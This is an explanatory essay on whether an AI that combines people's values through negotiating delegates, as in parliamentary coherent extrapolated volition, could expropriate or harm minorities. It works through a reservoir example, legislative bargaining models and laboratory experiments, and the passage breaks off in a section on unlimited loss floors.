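# Can an AI that combines human values by bargaining expropriate or harm minorities?

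## What it means for an AI to settle value disagreements by negotiation

People disagree about values, so an AI meant to serve many of them needs a way to decide what to do when they want different things. Some proposals for aligning AI with human values give each person a delegate, an idealised negotiator who knows what that person wants and pursues nothing else. The delegates bargain and vote, and the AI carries out the result. Whether this procedure can leave a minority destitute, or worse, depends on its rules, including some that seem like technicalities.

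Suppose five neighbours, Ada, Bo, Carl, Dina and Emil, share a reservoir that yields 100 units of water a year, and each now draws 20. Each neighbour has a delegate, and an AI that runs the sluice gates carries out whatever division the delegates approve. A proposal needs three votes to pass, a threshold called the quota. If the delegates of Ada, Bo and Carl form a coalition (a group that votes together), they can give their own three people a third of the water each and leave Dina and Emil with none. This can happen even when the AI works correctly and every delegate does their job.

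### Why extrapolated wishes still need a rule for disagreement

The best-known plan for an AI that serves everybody is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B because he wants the diamond, and a helpful machine would work that out. Extrapolation carries this reasoning much further, to what people would want after learning more and arguing longer.

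Extrapolating people's wishes would resolve some disagreements, because they rest on mistakes, but not others. In Yudkowsky's later reference page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts where extrapolated wishes agree and otherwise stays out. It prevents people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object, but leaves pizza toppings alone. However, there may be little agreement to act on. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks quickly as more people are counted, until only abstractions such as "justice" remain, which are too coarse to tell a machine what to do. Staying out is also not always possible, since an AI that leaves the sluice gates where they are still affects how the water is divided.

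Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) offered some guidance for contested cases, but no formula. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the majority would not always prevail. Blocking an action should also take less agreement than starting one. But Yudkowsky acknowledged a real possibility, under CEV as he then construed it, that a unified 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declined to add a bill of rights to prevent this because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would themselves have taken over the world. The only check he allowed was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the result and refuse it.

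### A parliament of theories becomes a parliament of people

The rule that later filled the gap was developed for moral uncertainty, in which one person does not know which moral theory is true and has to act anyway. According to *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested a "moral parliament" for this problem in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom sketched it in a 2009 blog post. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability that the person assigns to it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

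The LessWrong forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces Bostrom's example of someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of well-being. This person would live mostly selfishly but might donate some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates give way on everything else and use their influence on the issue they care about most. Bostrom acknowledged that the model was incomplete. In a comment that the thread also quotes, he wanted to stipulate that delegates do not blackmail one another but had no full account of what that excludes, and he had no rule for who sets the agenda.

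Yudkowsky's reference page applied the same device to CEV, with people in place of theories. The appeal was again the concentration of influence. Yudkowsky reasoned that hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposed it ought to be able to prevent it. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, named the combination parliamentary CEV (PCEV) and made it more definite. In PCEV, delegates for billions of people negotiate and then hold a single vote on which successor AI to build. They vote only once because a parliament that settles questions one at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a defect that Newberry and Ord acknowledge in their own proposal. Dale and Saad also motivate a parliamentary approach to alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

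The change from theories to people matters because a theory has no welfare. Utilitarianism does not suffer when egoism outvotes it inside one person's head, but Emil goes without water when his delegate loses. Newberry and Ord defended the procedure only as a way to manage one's own doubts. It can be sensible for that purpose and still be a dangerous way to govern other people.

### Proportional chances voting

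Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates negotiate, and may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, introduce new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, whereas in an ordinary plurality election the option with the most votes would win. If three delegates vote for one division of the water and two vote for another, the first has a 60% chance of winning and the second has a 40% chance.

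Working out how the lottery affects the bargaining requires a measure of how good each outcome is for each person by that person's own standards, which economists call utility. Suppose that each extra unit of water matters less to a neighbour the more they already have, and let utility be the square root of the units received. Under plain majority rule, Ada, Bo and Carl can each secure 33.3 units, a utility of about 5.8. An even split would give them 20 units each, a utility of about 4.5, so their delegates have no reason to offer one.

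If talks break down and a lottery decides, the delegates of Ada, Bo and Carl vote to split everything in thirds among those three, and the delegates of Dina and Emil vote for 50 units each for those two. Ada, Bo and Carl each face a 60% chance of an outcome they value at 5.8, so the gamble is worth about 3.5 to each of them. Dina and Emil each face a 40% chance of an outcome they value at 7.1, so it is worth about 2.8 to each of them. All five would prefer a certain even split, but other deals also beat the gamble. The gamble is worth as much as a sure 12 units to each person in the majority and a sure 8 units each to Dina and Emil, so a deal that gave the majority 27 units each and Dina and Emil 9.5 each would also leave everyone better off. The lottery therefore gives Dina and Emil some bargaining power but doesn't guarantee them an equal share.

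This is the reason that Newberry and Ord give for the rule. Under plurality voting, a group with more than half the votes is in effect a dictator, and they want a parliament that resists this "tyranny of the majority". Cederborg, who is otherwise hostile to PCEV, agrees about what the lottery prevents. Without it, Cederborg writes, any solid majority, however narrow, could do anything at all to everyone else. (A solid majority is one whose members agree about everything that is up for decision.)

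A real lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost everyone detests. Newberry and Ord therefore add a stipulation that goes back to Bostrom's post. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice, but this parliament is imaginary, so its designer can assume that the delegates don't know.

That move leaves minorities protected only by what the delegates believe while they negotiate, not by how the votes are counted. If the talks over the reservoir fail for any reason, three votes beat two, and Dina and Emil get nothing, just as they would under majority rule. The stipulation is also an odd fit for CEV, which is based on what people would want if they knew more, because the delegates representing those people must stay wrong about the one fact that governs their own bargaining.

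Newberry and Ord distinguish their rule from "Random Dictator", a known procedure in which a voter drawn by lot decides. The arithmetic is similar, but their delegates bargain first, so the winning ballot may well be a compromise. Still, the delegates believe that one who refuses every compromise keeps a small chance of deciding everything, which gives leverage to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt the others. Cederborg raised this objection, and Yudkowsky has accepted it.

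Newberry and Ord judge by plausibility how far bargaining leads to compromise. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner under moral uncertainty. Of the 100 delegates in her parliament, 40 hold that only human welfare counts and favour pork pie, 30 care about pigs but not clams and favour linguine with clams, 10 care about all animals and favour lentil curry, and 20 follow an absolute ban on pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none strongly opposes. They also say that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict. If a parliament like this had power over people's lives, a description of its delegates would therefore not be enough to show who is safe, and one would also have to model how they bargain.

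### Bargaining instead of adding up

The obvious alternative to all this negotiating is to add up everyone's utilities and choose the option with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave it a theoretical footing. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the argument assumes that every person, and the AI too, obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. It then follows that the AI must maximise a weighted sum,

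U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where x is an outcome, Uᵢ is the utility of person i, and the weights wᵢ are fixed. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that adding up utilities requires comparisons between people that utility theory cannot supply. In the reservoir example, the best division depends on these comparisons. If each unit of water is worth the same to everyone no matter how much they have, the total is 100 under every complete division, so the AI is indifferent between an even split and giving Ada all the water. If Ada gets slightly more utility from each unit than her neighbours do, the total is highest when she has all of it. With the square-root utilities, an even split gives the highest total. Maximizing the sum can therefore protect minorities or ruin them, depending on utility scales that somebody has to choose.

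Critics also argue that if most of the people who rate an AI's outputs are insensitive to certain forms of discrimination, a system trained on their pooled ratings will almost certainly cause harm. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise warns that a system can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any developer able to build an AI that impartially maximises humanity's total satisfaction would have an incentive to do so.

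Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected negotiate the standards an AI must follow. Negotiators need not agree on a single scale of value, since each can judge a deal from their own point of view. On one account they discuss, an agreement is fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position. Their argument supports bargaining but hardly supports PCEV, because they want many AI systems, each bound by norms suited to its role, and reject aligning one powerful system with humanity as a whole.

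*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) arrives at bargaining from a different starting point. Two parties, such as two nations or a couple buying a household robot, can share one machine or get one each. If the shared machine does not offer each of them enough, they will fall back on separate and possibly competing machines. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, such as repairing a leak so that each neighbour gets 22 units instead of 20. Sensible parties look for a Pareto optimal policy, which leaves no such improvement to be made. Critch proves that when the parties hold different beliefs, a fixed weighted sum will not in general produce such a policy. The machine has to shift priority over time towards whichever party's beliefs better predicted what it observes. If Ada and Emil start with equal weight, and a drought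 comes that Ada had given a 10% chance and Emil 40%, Emil's weight becomes four times Ada's. Both could have freely agreed to this bet beforehand, each expecting to be the better forecaster, even though it leaves one of them with little say.

The parties in Critch's model can walk away, which limits how bad a deal either will accept. Emil can't walk away if the AI controls the only reservoir. The terms he can hold out for depend on what happens to him if talks fail, and formal bargaining theories, such as John Nash's, also start from that outcome.

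Language models already carry out simple versions of this negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model list everyone involved in a situation, list the possible actions, and simulate the deal they would reach if all of them could take part. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes training on 25 pairs of opposed personas, with a judge model that checks whether the two agents have explicitly agreed on one plan. Neither agent can outvote the other when both must consent. Coalitions become a problem only with three or more parties, when some of them can reach a decision without the rest.

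### Losing out, losing something, and losing without limit

People who worry about minorities under such a procedure may have different outcomes in mind. They may fear that a person could get nothing from the AI's decision, that a person could lose what they already had, or that there is no limit to how much worse off the procedure could make someone. Each of these outcomes is well defined only once a baseline is specified.

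How much Dina and Emil lose by getting nothing depends on what they had before. If the reservoir is new, a vote that excludes them leaves them no worse off than before, though they miss out on a gain. If each was already drawing 20 units, the same vote takes 20 units from each. The effect on their welfare also depends on what other water they have, since getting none from the reservoir is a nuisance to someone with a private well and a catastrophe for someone without one.

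Losses can be measured from two baselines that are easy to confuse. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if a proposal fails, which here gives each neighbour 20 units. The disagreement point is what everyone receives if no agreement is ever reached. Suppose the dam needs joint upkeep. Without a lasting agreement, it silts up and each neighbour is left with 5 units from rain barrels. Now suppose the coalition proposes 30 units each for Ada, Bo and Carl and 5 each for Dina and Emil.

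| Baseline | Change for Ada, Bo and Carl, each | Change for Dina and Emil, each |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo (20 units each) | +10 | −15 |
| Disagreement point (5 units each) | +25 | 0 |
| No prior claim to the water (0 units each) | +30 | +5 |

The proposal is a Pareto improvement over the disagreement point, but it is expropriation relative to the status quo because it benefits some people by taking from others what they would have had. An assurance that an AI will make only Pareto improvements is therefore of little use until someone specifies which baseline in the table applies.

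Harm is broader than expropriation because it includes anything that makes someone worse off than the baseline, whether or not anyone profits. It can be a side effect, as when the coalition raises the dam and floods Emil's field. It can also be the goal, if Bo hates Emil and would give something up to see the field flooded. One reviewer of Cederborg's post remarked that the problem he found in PCEV can arise with just five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking.

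If the delegates decide only about water, Emil can lose at most 20 units compared with the status quo, because he cannot receive less than zero. A lowest possible payoff like this, set by the rules or by the facts, is a loss floor. If the AI will do whatever the delegates vote for, including things to Emil's house, his body or his children, that floor no longer applies, and if the AI is capable enough there may be no floor at all. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that CEV had the theoretical power to do "arbitrarily awful things" if the extrapolation went wrong.

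Lowering the baseline from 20 units to 5 makes each of Emil's losses 15 units smaller, but his losses still have no limit. A baseline can also be terrible in itself. If it includes some chance that a person who wants Emil to suffer will decide everything, a deal under which he suffers somewhat less counts as a gain for him.

"Minority" is ambiguous too. It may mean a fixed group, such as people of one faith or the families upstream, whom the others would vote against on any question. It may also mean whoever a coalition happens to leave out. When five neighbours who care only about their own water divide it by majority vote, there are ten possible coalitions of three, and each neighbour is outside four of them. If Dina and Emil are left out this year, it could be Ada and Carl next year. A bill of rights that names a vulnerable group might help the families upstream, but it would not help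 someone who is in the minority only because others made a deal first.

A fixed minority facing a solid majority is in the worse position, because no rival coalition will ever need its votes. In ordinary politics it still has some protection outside the voting rules. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49% of a population without losses or risk, and that a narrow majority that barely cares about the persecution will not vote for it if it would mean civil war. An AI powerful enough to carry out any decision without resistance would remove that deterrent.

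## How majority bargaining leaves some delegates with nothing

In the reservoir example, the delegates of Ada, Bo and Carl had enough votes to give all the water to those three people. Whether they would do so, and how they would split it, depends on the bargaining before the vote. The standard model of that bargaining comes from Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), which had in mind legislators who each want to serve their own district.

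### One proposal, one vote, and then another round

An odd number n of delegates bargain over how to divide a surplus of size 1. In each round, a lottery picks one delegate to propose a division, and each delegate has probability 1/n of being picked. The others can vote for or against the proposal but cannot amend it, which legislatures call a closed rule. If a majority approves, the game ends. If not, nobody gets anything that round, and a new lottery picks the next proposer. A share agreed one round later is worth d times as much today, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Delegates with d = 1 are perfectly patient. Each delegate cares only about the share of the person they represent, and no proposal can give anyone less than zero.

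A delegate votes for any proposal that offers at least their continuation value, which is what they expect to get if the proposal fails and bargaining continues. If v is the share a delegate can expect at the start of a round, the continuation value is d × v. The proposer already has one vote and needs (n−1)/2 more. The proposer keeps the largest share by offering exactly d × v to that many delegates and nothing to the rest, because anything given to a delegate whose vote isn't needed comes out of the proposer's own share. The proposer and these partners form a minimum winning coalition, a group with just enough votes to pass the proposal.

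It remains to find v. With probability 1/n a delegate gets to propose, and keeps whatever remains after paying the partners. With probability (n−1)/n somebody else proposes. That proposer picks half of the other delegates at random, so the chance of being a paid partner is (n−1)/(2n). Therefore

v = (1/n) × [1 − ((n−1)/2) × d × v] + ((n−1)/(2n)) × d × v.

The two terms containing d × v cancel, because what a delegate gives away as proposer equals, on average, what they receive as a partner, so v = 1/n. The first proposal passes, giving each partner d/n, the proposer 1 − d(n−1)/(2n), and the other (n−1)/2 delegates zero.

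For the five neighbours with d = 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. If the lottery picks Ada's delegate, Ada gets 60 units of water, two others get 20 each, and the last two get none. Bo's delegate accepts 20 units because refusing would give Bo a 20% chance of proposing and keeping 60, a 40% chance of getting 20 as somebody's partner, and a 40% chance of nothing, which averages 20 units. If delay makes the water worth less, Bo's delegate will accept less. With d = 0.8, the split is 68, 16, 16, 0 and 0.

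This calculation treats 60 units as three times as good as 20. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of the water received, as in the earlier lottery example, so that people strongly prefer a safe share to a gamble. The smallest offer x that a partner accepts now satisfies √x = 0.2 × √(100 − 2x) + 0.4 × √x, which gives about 9 units and leaves Ada with 82. The more people dread ending up with nothing, the less water a proposer has to offer for their delegates' votes.

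Under the same formula, if there were 8 billion perfectly patient delegates who cared only about shares, one delegate would get half of everything, about 4 billion would get one eight-billionth each, and about 4 billion would get nothing.

### Equal chances and unequal results

Before the lottery, every neighbour in this model has the same expected share. With d = 1, each has a 20% chance of 60 units and a 40% chance of 20, which averages 20 units, the same as an even split. If the neighbours divided a fresh 100 units every week, with a new lottery each time, their totals would even out over the years.

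Wins and losses can't average out over repeated votes when a decision is made only once and can't be reversed, such as parliamentary CEV's vote on a successor AI. A person whose delegate is outside the winning coalition has no later vote in which to recover.

Equal chances are also compatible with very unequal rules. In *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024) study a version in which members spend effort competing for the right to propose, and a designer chooses both the terms of that contest and the quota. They show that the designer's best quota is a single vote, so whoever wins the right to propose takes everything. This holds even when the designer's only aim is to spread bargaining power fairly in advance. A designer who wants to protect the losers has to look at the shares members end up with as well as their chances beforehand.

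In Baron and Ferejohn's model, delegates have nothing until they agree, so those outside the coalition only miss out on a gain. If each delegate already held 20 units, the same vote would expropriate those outside the coalition by taking their 20 units.

### What amendments change

Under the closed rule, Dina's delegate cannot interrupt Ada's to offer Bo a better deal. An open rule comes close to allowing this, because after the first proposal a lottery picks another delegate, who may either second the proposal, which brings it to a vote, or propose an amendment. In Baron and Ferejohn's version, the delegates then vote on whether the amendment replaces the original, and a new round begins.

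This means the proposer has to offer each partner more. A delegate who might get the chance to rewrite the proposal will second it only if it gives them about as much as they could expect from making their own. The proposer doesn't know who will get that chance, so they have to weigh what they would give up to satisfy more delegates against the risk that a dissatisfied one will amend the proposal.

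Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a delegate who would amend a proposal would also vote against it. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) drops that assumption. A delegate may want to amend a proposal but still vote yes once somebody else has seconded it, because a rejection would send everyone back to the start. A proposer can therefore offer large shares to a few delegates, so that they will second the proposal, and smaller shares to others who will only vote yes. The table gives the shares for very patient delegates. The open-rule row for five delegates follows from Britz and Gersbach's equations, and the result for 51 is their own.

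| Delegates and rule | Proposer's share | Partners' shares | Delegates with nothing | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, closed | 60% | 2 get 20% each | 2 | none |
| 5, open | 41% | 2 get 29% each | 2 | 1 round |
| 51, closed | 51% | 25 get 2% each | 25 | none |
| 51, open | 27% | 7 get 5.4% each, 18 get 2% each | 25 | about 6 rounds |

Amendments roughly halve the proposer's share in the larger group, but the difference goes to a few partners, so just as many delegates get nothing. The proposer gives everyone a share only when delay would wipe out nearly all of a share's value. With 51 delegates and d = 0.02, Britz and Gersbach find that the proposer keeps half and gives each of the other 50 delegates 1% so that nobody amends.

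Delays grow with the size of the group. When delegates are patient, a proposer does best to offer a share to roughly √n of them in return for seconding the proposal, and the expected delay is also roughly √n rounds, or about 90,000 rounds for 8 billion delegates. That may not matter if the delegates are simulations that negotiate quickly. If delay reduces the surplus's value, though, an open rule can be worse for everybody. At d = 0.5 with 51 delegates, waiting destroys two thirds of that value, and even the delegates who don't propose would expect to get slightly more under the closed rule.

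### Who ends up outside the coalition

In the basic model, the delegates are interchangeable, so proposers choose partners at random and nobody can predict who will be left out.

Proposers help to keep it that way by choosing partners who demand less. Suppose that the other four delegates, for no particular reason, never included Emil's. He would then get water only when his own delegate proposed, and his expected share would fall to about 11 units while everyone else's rose to about 22. His delegate would now accept half of what the others demand, so any proposer who cared only about water would do better by including him. *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2001) applies the same logic to members with different numbers of votes. Proposers replace partners who demand more per vote with partners who demand less until, in most cases, all members demand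 the same amount per vote.

A minority therefore lasts only if something keeps its members outside even when their delegates would settle for little. A good fallback could do this. Suppose that if talks fail, Emil can buy 30 units from a neighbouring valley, while the others can buy only 10 each. The offer lapses once the five reach a deal. Emil's delegate won't accept less than 30 units in the final vote. Ada's delegate needs two more votes and can get them from any two of Bo's, Carl's and Dina's delegates by offering 10 units each. Emil gets nothing because his fallback is better, although the same fallback would help him if every delegate had a veto.

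In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) had laboratory groups bargain when members would receive different amounts if talks failed. According to Merkel and Vanberg's summary in *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, most proposals formed minimum winning coalitions, with only enough members to pass the proposal, and usually excluded the responder who would receive more if talks failed.

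Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, ran an extreme version with students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine (UCI). In their simplest game, three people voted once on a single proposal. If it failed, the proposer and one other person would each get 5% of the prize, and the third would get 90%. At Caltech, 86% of proposals offered a meaningful share to only one other person, and all of those left out the person who would have received 90% without a deal. At UCI, 68% of proposals offered a meaningful share to only one other person, and 99% of those left out the person with the 90% fallback.

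Some coalitions may also achieve more than others. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the surplus is the same size whoever shares it, but people with compatible aims can often produce more together than people with conflicting aims. Battaglini's *Coalition Formation in Legislative Bargaining* (2019) gives each possible coalition C its own value V(C). A formateur, the politician responsible for forming a government, picks a coalition and bargains with its members, but can drop them and try another. Any round of talks may collapse, and somebody else may then become formateur.

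For given fallbacks, as the time between offers shrinks, each member i of the chosen coalition gets

uᵢ + [V(C) − the sum of the members' fallbacks] / (number of members),

where uᵢ is the member's own fallback. The formateur has no special claim on the surplus. A threat to switch partners isn't fully credible, so each partner can hold out for an equal part of the gain. The formateur's advantage lies in choosing the coalition.

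Suppose that Ada's delegate is the formateur, all the fallbacks are zero, and Ada, Bo and Carl farm along one canal. Together they can get 120 units of use out of the water, while any three that include Dina or Emil can get only 90. Ada's share is therefore 40 with Bo and Carl but 30 with any other pair. Adding Dina to the canal group would raise the total to 140 but reduce Ada's share to 35, so Ada's delegate would leave Dina out every year. Dina's delegate cannot get in by having a lower fallback than the others, since everyone's is already zero.

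Battaglini shows that when a collapse in negotiations passes the role of formateur to someone else, there may be several equilibria, and if the coalitions' values are close enough together, the least valuable coalition forms in one of them. But the model also allows for coalitions larger than needed to win, which would exclude fewer people. A study that Battaglini cites counted more than 80 of these oversized governments in European democracies after the Second World War, compared with 74 minimum winning ones. Models in the style of Baron and Ferejohn imply that the formateur's party should take about three quarters of the spoils, but real cabinets show no premium of that size. Still, governments that include every party are extremely rare.

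For an AI that serves many people, a shared religion, language or idea of a good life could take the place of the canal. People make productive partners when the AI can satisfy their wishes together. People whose wishes clash with most others' would tend to be left out, whichever delegate in the larger group proposes.

### What people do when they divide money

Experimenters have often tested Baron and Ferejohn's model because its predictions are exact. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analysed the data from all the majority-rule experiments based on it through 2018. As the model predicts, the most common outcome was a minimum winning coalition, proposers asked for more than their partners got, and most groups agreed without delay. However, people punished proposers whose offers had failed, and those who had supported them, by offering them less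 later, whereas delegates in the basic model ignore the past.

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, compared the closed and open rules. Groups of five students divided $25, and the sum shrank by 20% after each failed round. Under the closed rule, the formula gives the proposer $17 and two partners $4 each. The students played 15 games, with new identities each time. They began close to an even split, but by the last five games 65% of closed-rule proposals gave the two worst-off members no more than $2 between them. Proposers asked for about $9 to $10 on average, far less than $17, and their partners got most of the difference.

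Under the open rule, only 4% of late proposals shut out two people in this way, although another 44% left one person with a dollar or less. With five members and this discount, two people should in theory get nothing under either rule. The students seem to have protected themselves against amendments by paying more people than they needed to. Under both rules, voters rejected every first-round offer below $4 and accepted nearly all offers of $5 or more. They gave little weight to what the worst-off member got.

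In the Caltech and UCI study, Agranov and colleagues examined why proposers take less than they could. They ran games with one, two and three rounds. In some of the longer games, everybody knew who would propose next, which in theory lets the first proposer take the whole prize. In the three-round game, nobody gets anything if all three proposals fail, so the last proposer can claim everything. The second proposer can therefore win the vote of another delegate who won't propose last by offering almost nothing, and the first proposer can do the same with another delegate who won't propose second.

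| Number of rounds (next proposer known) | Predicted share for first proposer | Caltech | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 61% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 43% |

The figures are averages over accepted first proposals, after the students had practised. Across all versions of the game, including those with less information about who would propose next, the first proposer's share should in theory have been between 54% and 100%. The students who proposed first took between 41% and 70%.

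Agranov and colleagues found that equal splits, either among all three people or between two of them, rose from 15% of proposals in the one-round game to 60% in the three-round game at Caltech, and from 14% to 83% at UCI. (These three-round figures are for games in which the first proposer would not propose next.) A simple concern for fairness doesn't explain the rise, because it should have made proposers about as generous in the short game as in the long ones. Voters, too, gave weight to equality in the three-round game but not in the one-round game. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people in a long game cannot tell how strong their position is, or whether others have worked it out, so an equal split is a safe offer. Given how people actually voted, it was also close to the most profitable one.

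The person outside the coalition often gained nothing from this restraint. In the three-round game at Caltech, 37% of accepted divisions gave two people equal shares and the third nothing, and only 15% gave all three equal shares. At UCI the two kinds were about equally common.

Merkel and Vanberg found much more generosity towards the third person. Their 198 students in Heidelberg first answered quiz questions, and each group of three then divided an amount of money that depended on the points its members had earned. In theory, a proposer under majority rule takes 73%, gives one partner 27% and leaves the third member with nothing. In the experiment, 84% of majority-rule proposals gave every member more than 5%. When all three had earned the same number of points, only 11% of proposals were minimum winning coalitions, which share the money among just enough members to pass the proposal.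 The figure was 66% in a similar experiment by Miller and Vanberg in which nobody had earned the money.

Fear of rejection doesn't explain this, since coalitions that excluded someone passed about as often as those that included everyone. Merkel and Vanberg conclude that people respected what others had earned. But they did so selectively. Students who had earned a lot favoured dividing the money in proportion to points, while those who had earned little favoured equal shares. The few who did exclude someone tended to choose a partner with the same number of points as themselves, so when two people had the same score, the third was at greater risk of being left out. When two people had earned one point each and the third had earned three, a one-point proposer who excluded someone usually excluded the top scorer. When two had earned three points and the third had earned one, a three-point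 proposer who excluded someone usually excluded the low scorer.

The restraint also weakened with practice. In the last four of the 12 games, about a quarter of majority-rule proposals left someone with less than 5%. In a similar experiment, Gantner and Oexl found that more than a third of late proposals gave one person less than 10%. They concluded that many people don't consistently respect others' claims when the voting rule lets them ignore those claims.

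### Would idealised delegates hold back?

These experiments give some reason for hope about people, but a delegate in an AI's parliament is supposed to be a better negotiator than any student. If people share because they are unsure how strong their bargaining position is, delegates who can work that out, and who know that the others can too, don't have that reason to share. The comparison between the two universities is consistent with this. Caltech students, who have higher average mathematics scores, moved towards equal splits more slowly as the game got harder, and their proposers always took more. But even Caltech students fell far short of perfect reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how much perfect reasoners would share.

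Practice and conversation don't help the delegates left with nothing either. Baranski and Morton found that both moved outcomes closer to the model's equilibrium. Idealised delegates would have as much of both as they wanted. Merkel and Vanberg cite experiments by Agranov and Tergiman in which free discussion made majority-rule agreements more unequal.

Respect for other people's claims, by contrast, needn't come from confusion. A delegate pursues what their person wants, so if Ada wants Emil to have water, her delegate will count his getting it as a benefit. Yudkowsky's version of extrapolation, which asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, might strengthen such wishes, or it might reveal some of them as habits that people would drop on reflection. The restraint in Heidelberg also depended on everyone having helped to produce the money. Most people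 will have done little to produce the wealth that a very capable AI could create, so their delegates may bargain under conditions closer to the experiments with unearned money, in which exclusion was common.

The 60–20–20 split also assumes that delegates use stationary strategies, meaning they behave the same way in every round whatever has happened before. Without this assumption, bargaining among three or more parties has a great many equilibria, as Britz and Gersbach note. Baron and Ferejohn defended the assumption by arguing that history-dependent strategies are too complicated. That argument is reasonable for busy politicians but not for delegates with unlimited time and memory.

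Such delegates could agree to reject any proposal that leaves someone without water and to exclude whoever proposed it from the next deal. If they are patient enough, the agreement can hold, because the next proposal can reward whoever turned down the bribe. But an agreement to punish anyone who offers Emil water can hold for the same reason.

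## When a majority can assign losses without limit

In the standard model of majority bargaining, the loss floor is zero, so Dina and Emil may get no water but keep everything else they own. With a lower floor, a majority could do much worse to them than deny them water.

### What happens when the floor drops

The following illustration changes one assumption of the closed-rule model by letting the proposer reduce anyone's payoff as far as a loss floor of −L and keep whatever is taken. The n delegates are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff, and d is again the discount factor.

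The proposer still needs (n−1)/2 other votes and still buys each of them for the continuation value, d × v. The remaining (n−1)/2 delegates have nothing the proposer wants except what their people own, so the proposer takes L from each. A delegate's expected payoff at the start of a round is therefore

v = (1/n) × [1 + ((n−1)/2) × L − ((n−1)/2) × d × v] + ((n−1)/(2n)) × (d × v − L).

The square bracket is what a proposer keeps. The last term covers the equal chances of being a partner, who gets d × v, and an outsider, who loses L. The terms in L cancel because the amount a delegate expects to seize as proposer equals the amount they expect to lose as an outsider. So v = 1/n, as before. Each partner still gets d/n, each outsider gets −L, and the proposer gets 1 − d(n−1)/(2n) + L(n−1)/2.

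For five perfectly patient delegates and L = 10, the payoffs are 20.6, 0.2, 0.2, −10 and −10. In the reservoir example, the surplus of 1 stands for 100 units of water, so L = 10 means that each neighbour has other property worth 1,000 units and the delegates may reassign all of it. If Ada's delegate proposes, Ada gains 2,060 units, Bo and Carl gain 20 each, and Dina and Emil lose everything they own. Bo's delegate votes for this because rejecting it would give Bo a 20% chance of gaining 2,060, a 40% chance of gaining 20 and a 40% chance of losing 1,000, which also averages a gain of 20.

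The proposer must give Bo 20 units for his vote whether Emil would lose nothing or lose his house. The quota determines how many people a proposer can leave out, but only the floor limits how much those people can lose. With 8 billion delegates, a single proposer could reduce about 4 billion people to the floor. If L has no upper limit, the procedure can make them arbitrarily worse off.

The proposer would do this even if taking the property wasted most of it, because the waste falls on people whose votes the proposer doesn't need. A fixed coalition of Ada, Bo and Carl might share the proceeds more evenly than in the model, but that wouldn't help Dina and Emil.

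### Fear makes votes cheaper

Few people are risk-neutral about losing their homes. Suppose instead that each neighbour's utility is the square root of everything they own, measured in units of water. Let w be the total wealth that a partner will settle for. Rejecting a proposal now means a 20% chance of proposing and ending up with 5,100 − 2w, a 40% chance of w and a 40% chance of nothing, so

√w = 0.2 × √(5,100 − 2w) + 0.4 × √w,

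which gives w of about 464. Bo started with 1,000 units' worth of property, and his delegate votes for a proposal that takes more than half of it.

| Most that anyone can lose | Each outsider | Each partner, risk-neutral | Proposer, risk-neutral | Each partner, risk-averse | Proposer, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +20 | +60 | +9 | +82 |
| 100 | −100 | +20 | +260 | −45 | +391 |
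| 1,000 | −1,000 | +20 | +2,060 | −536 | +3,173 |

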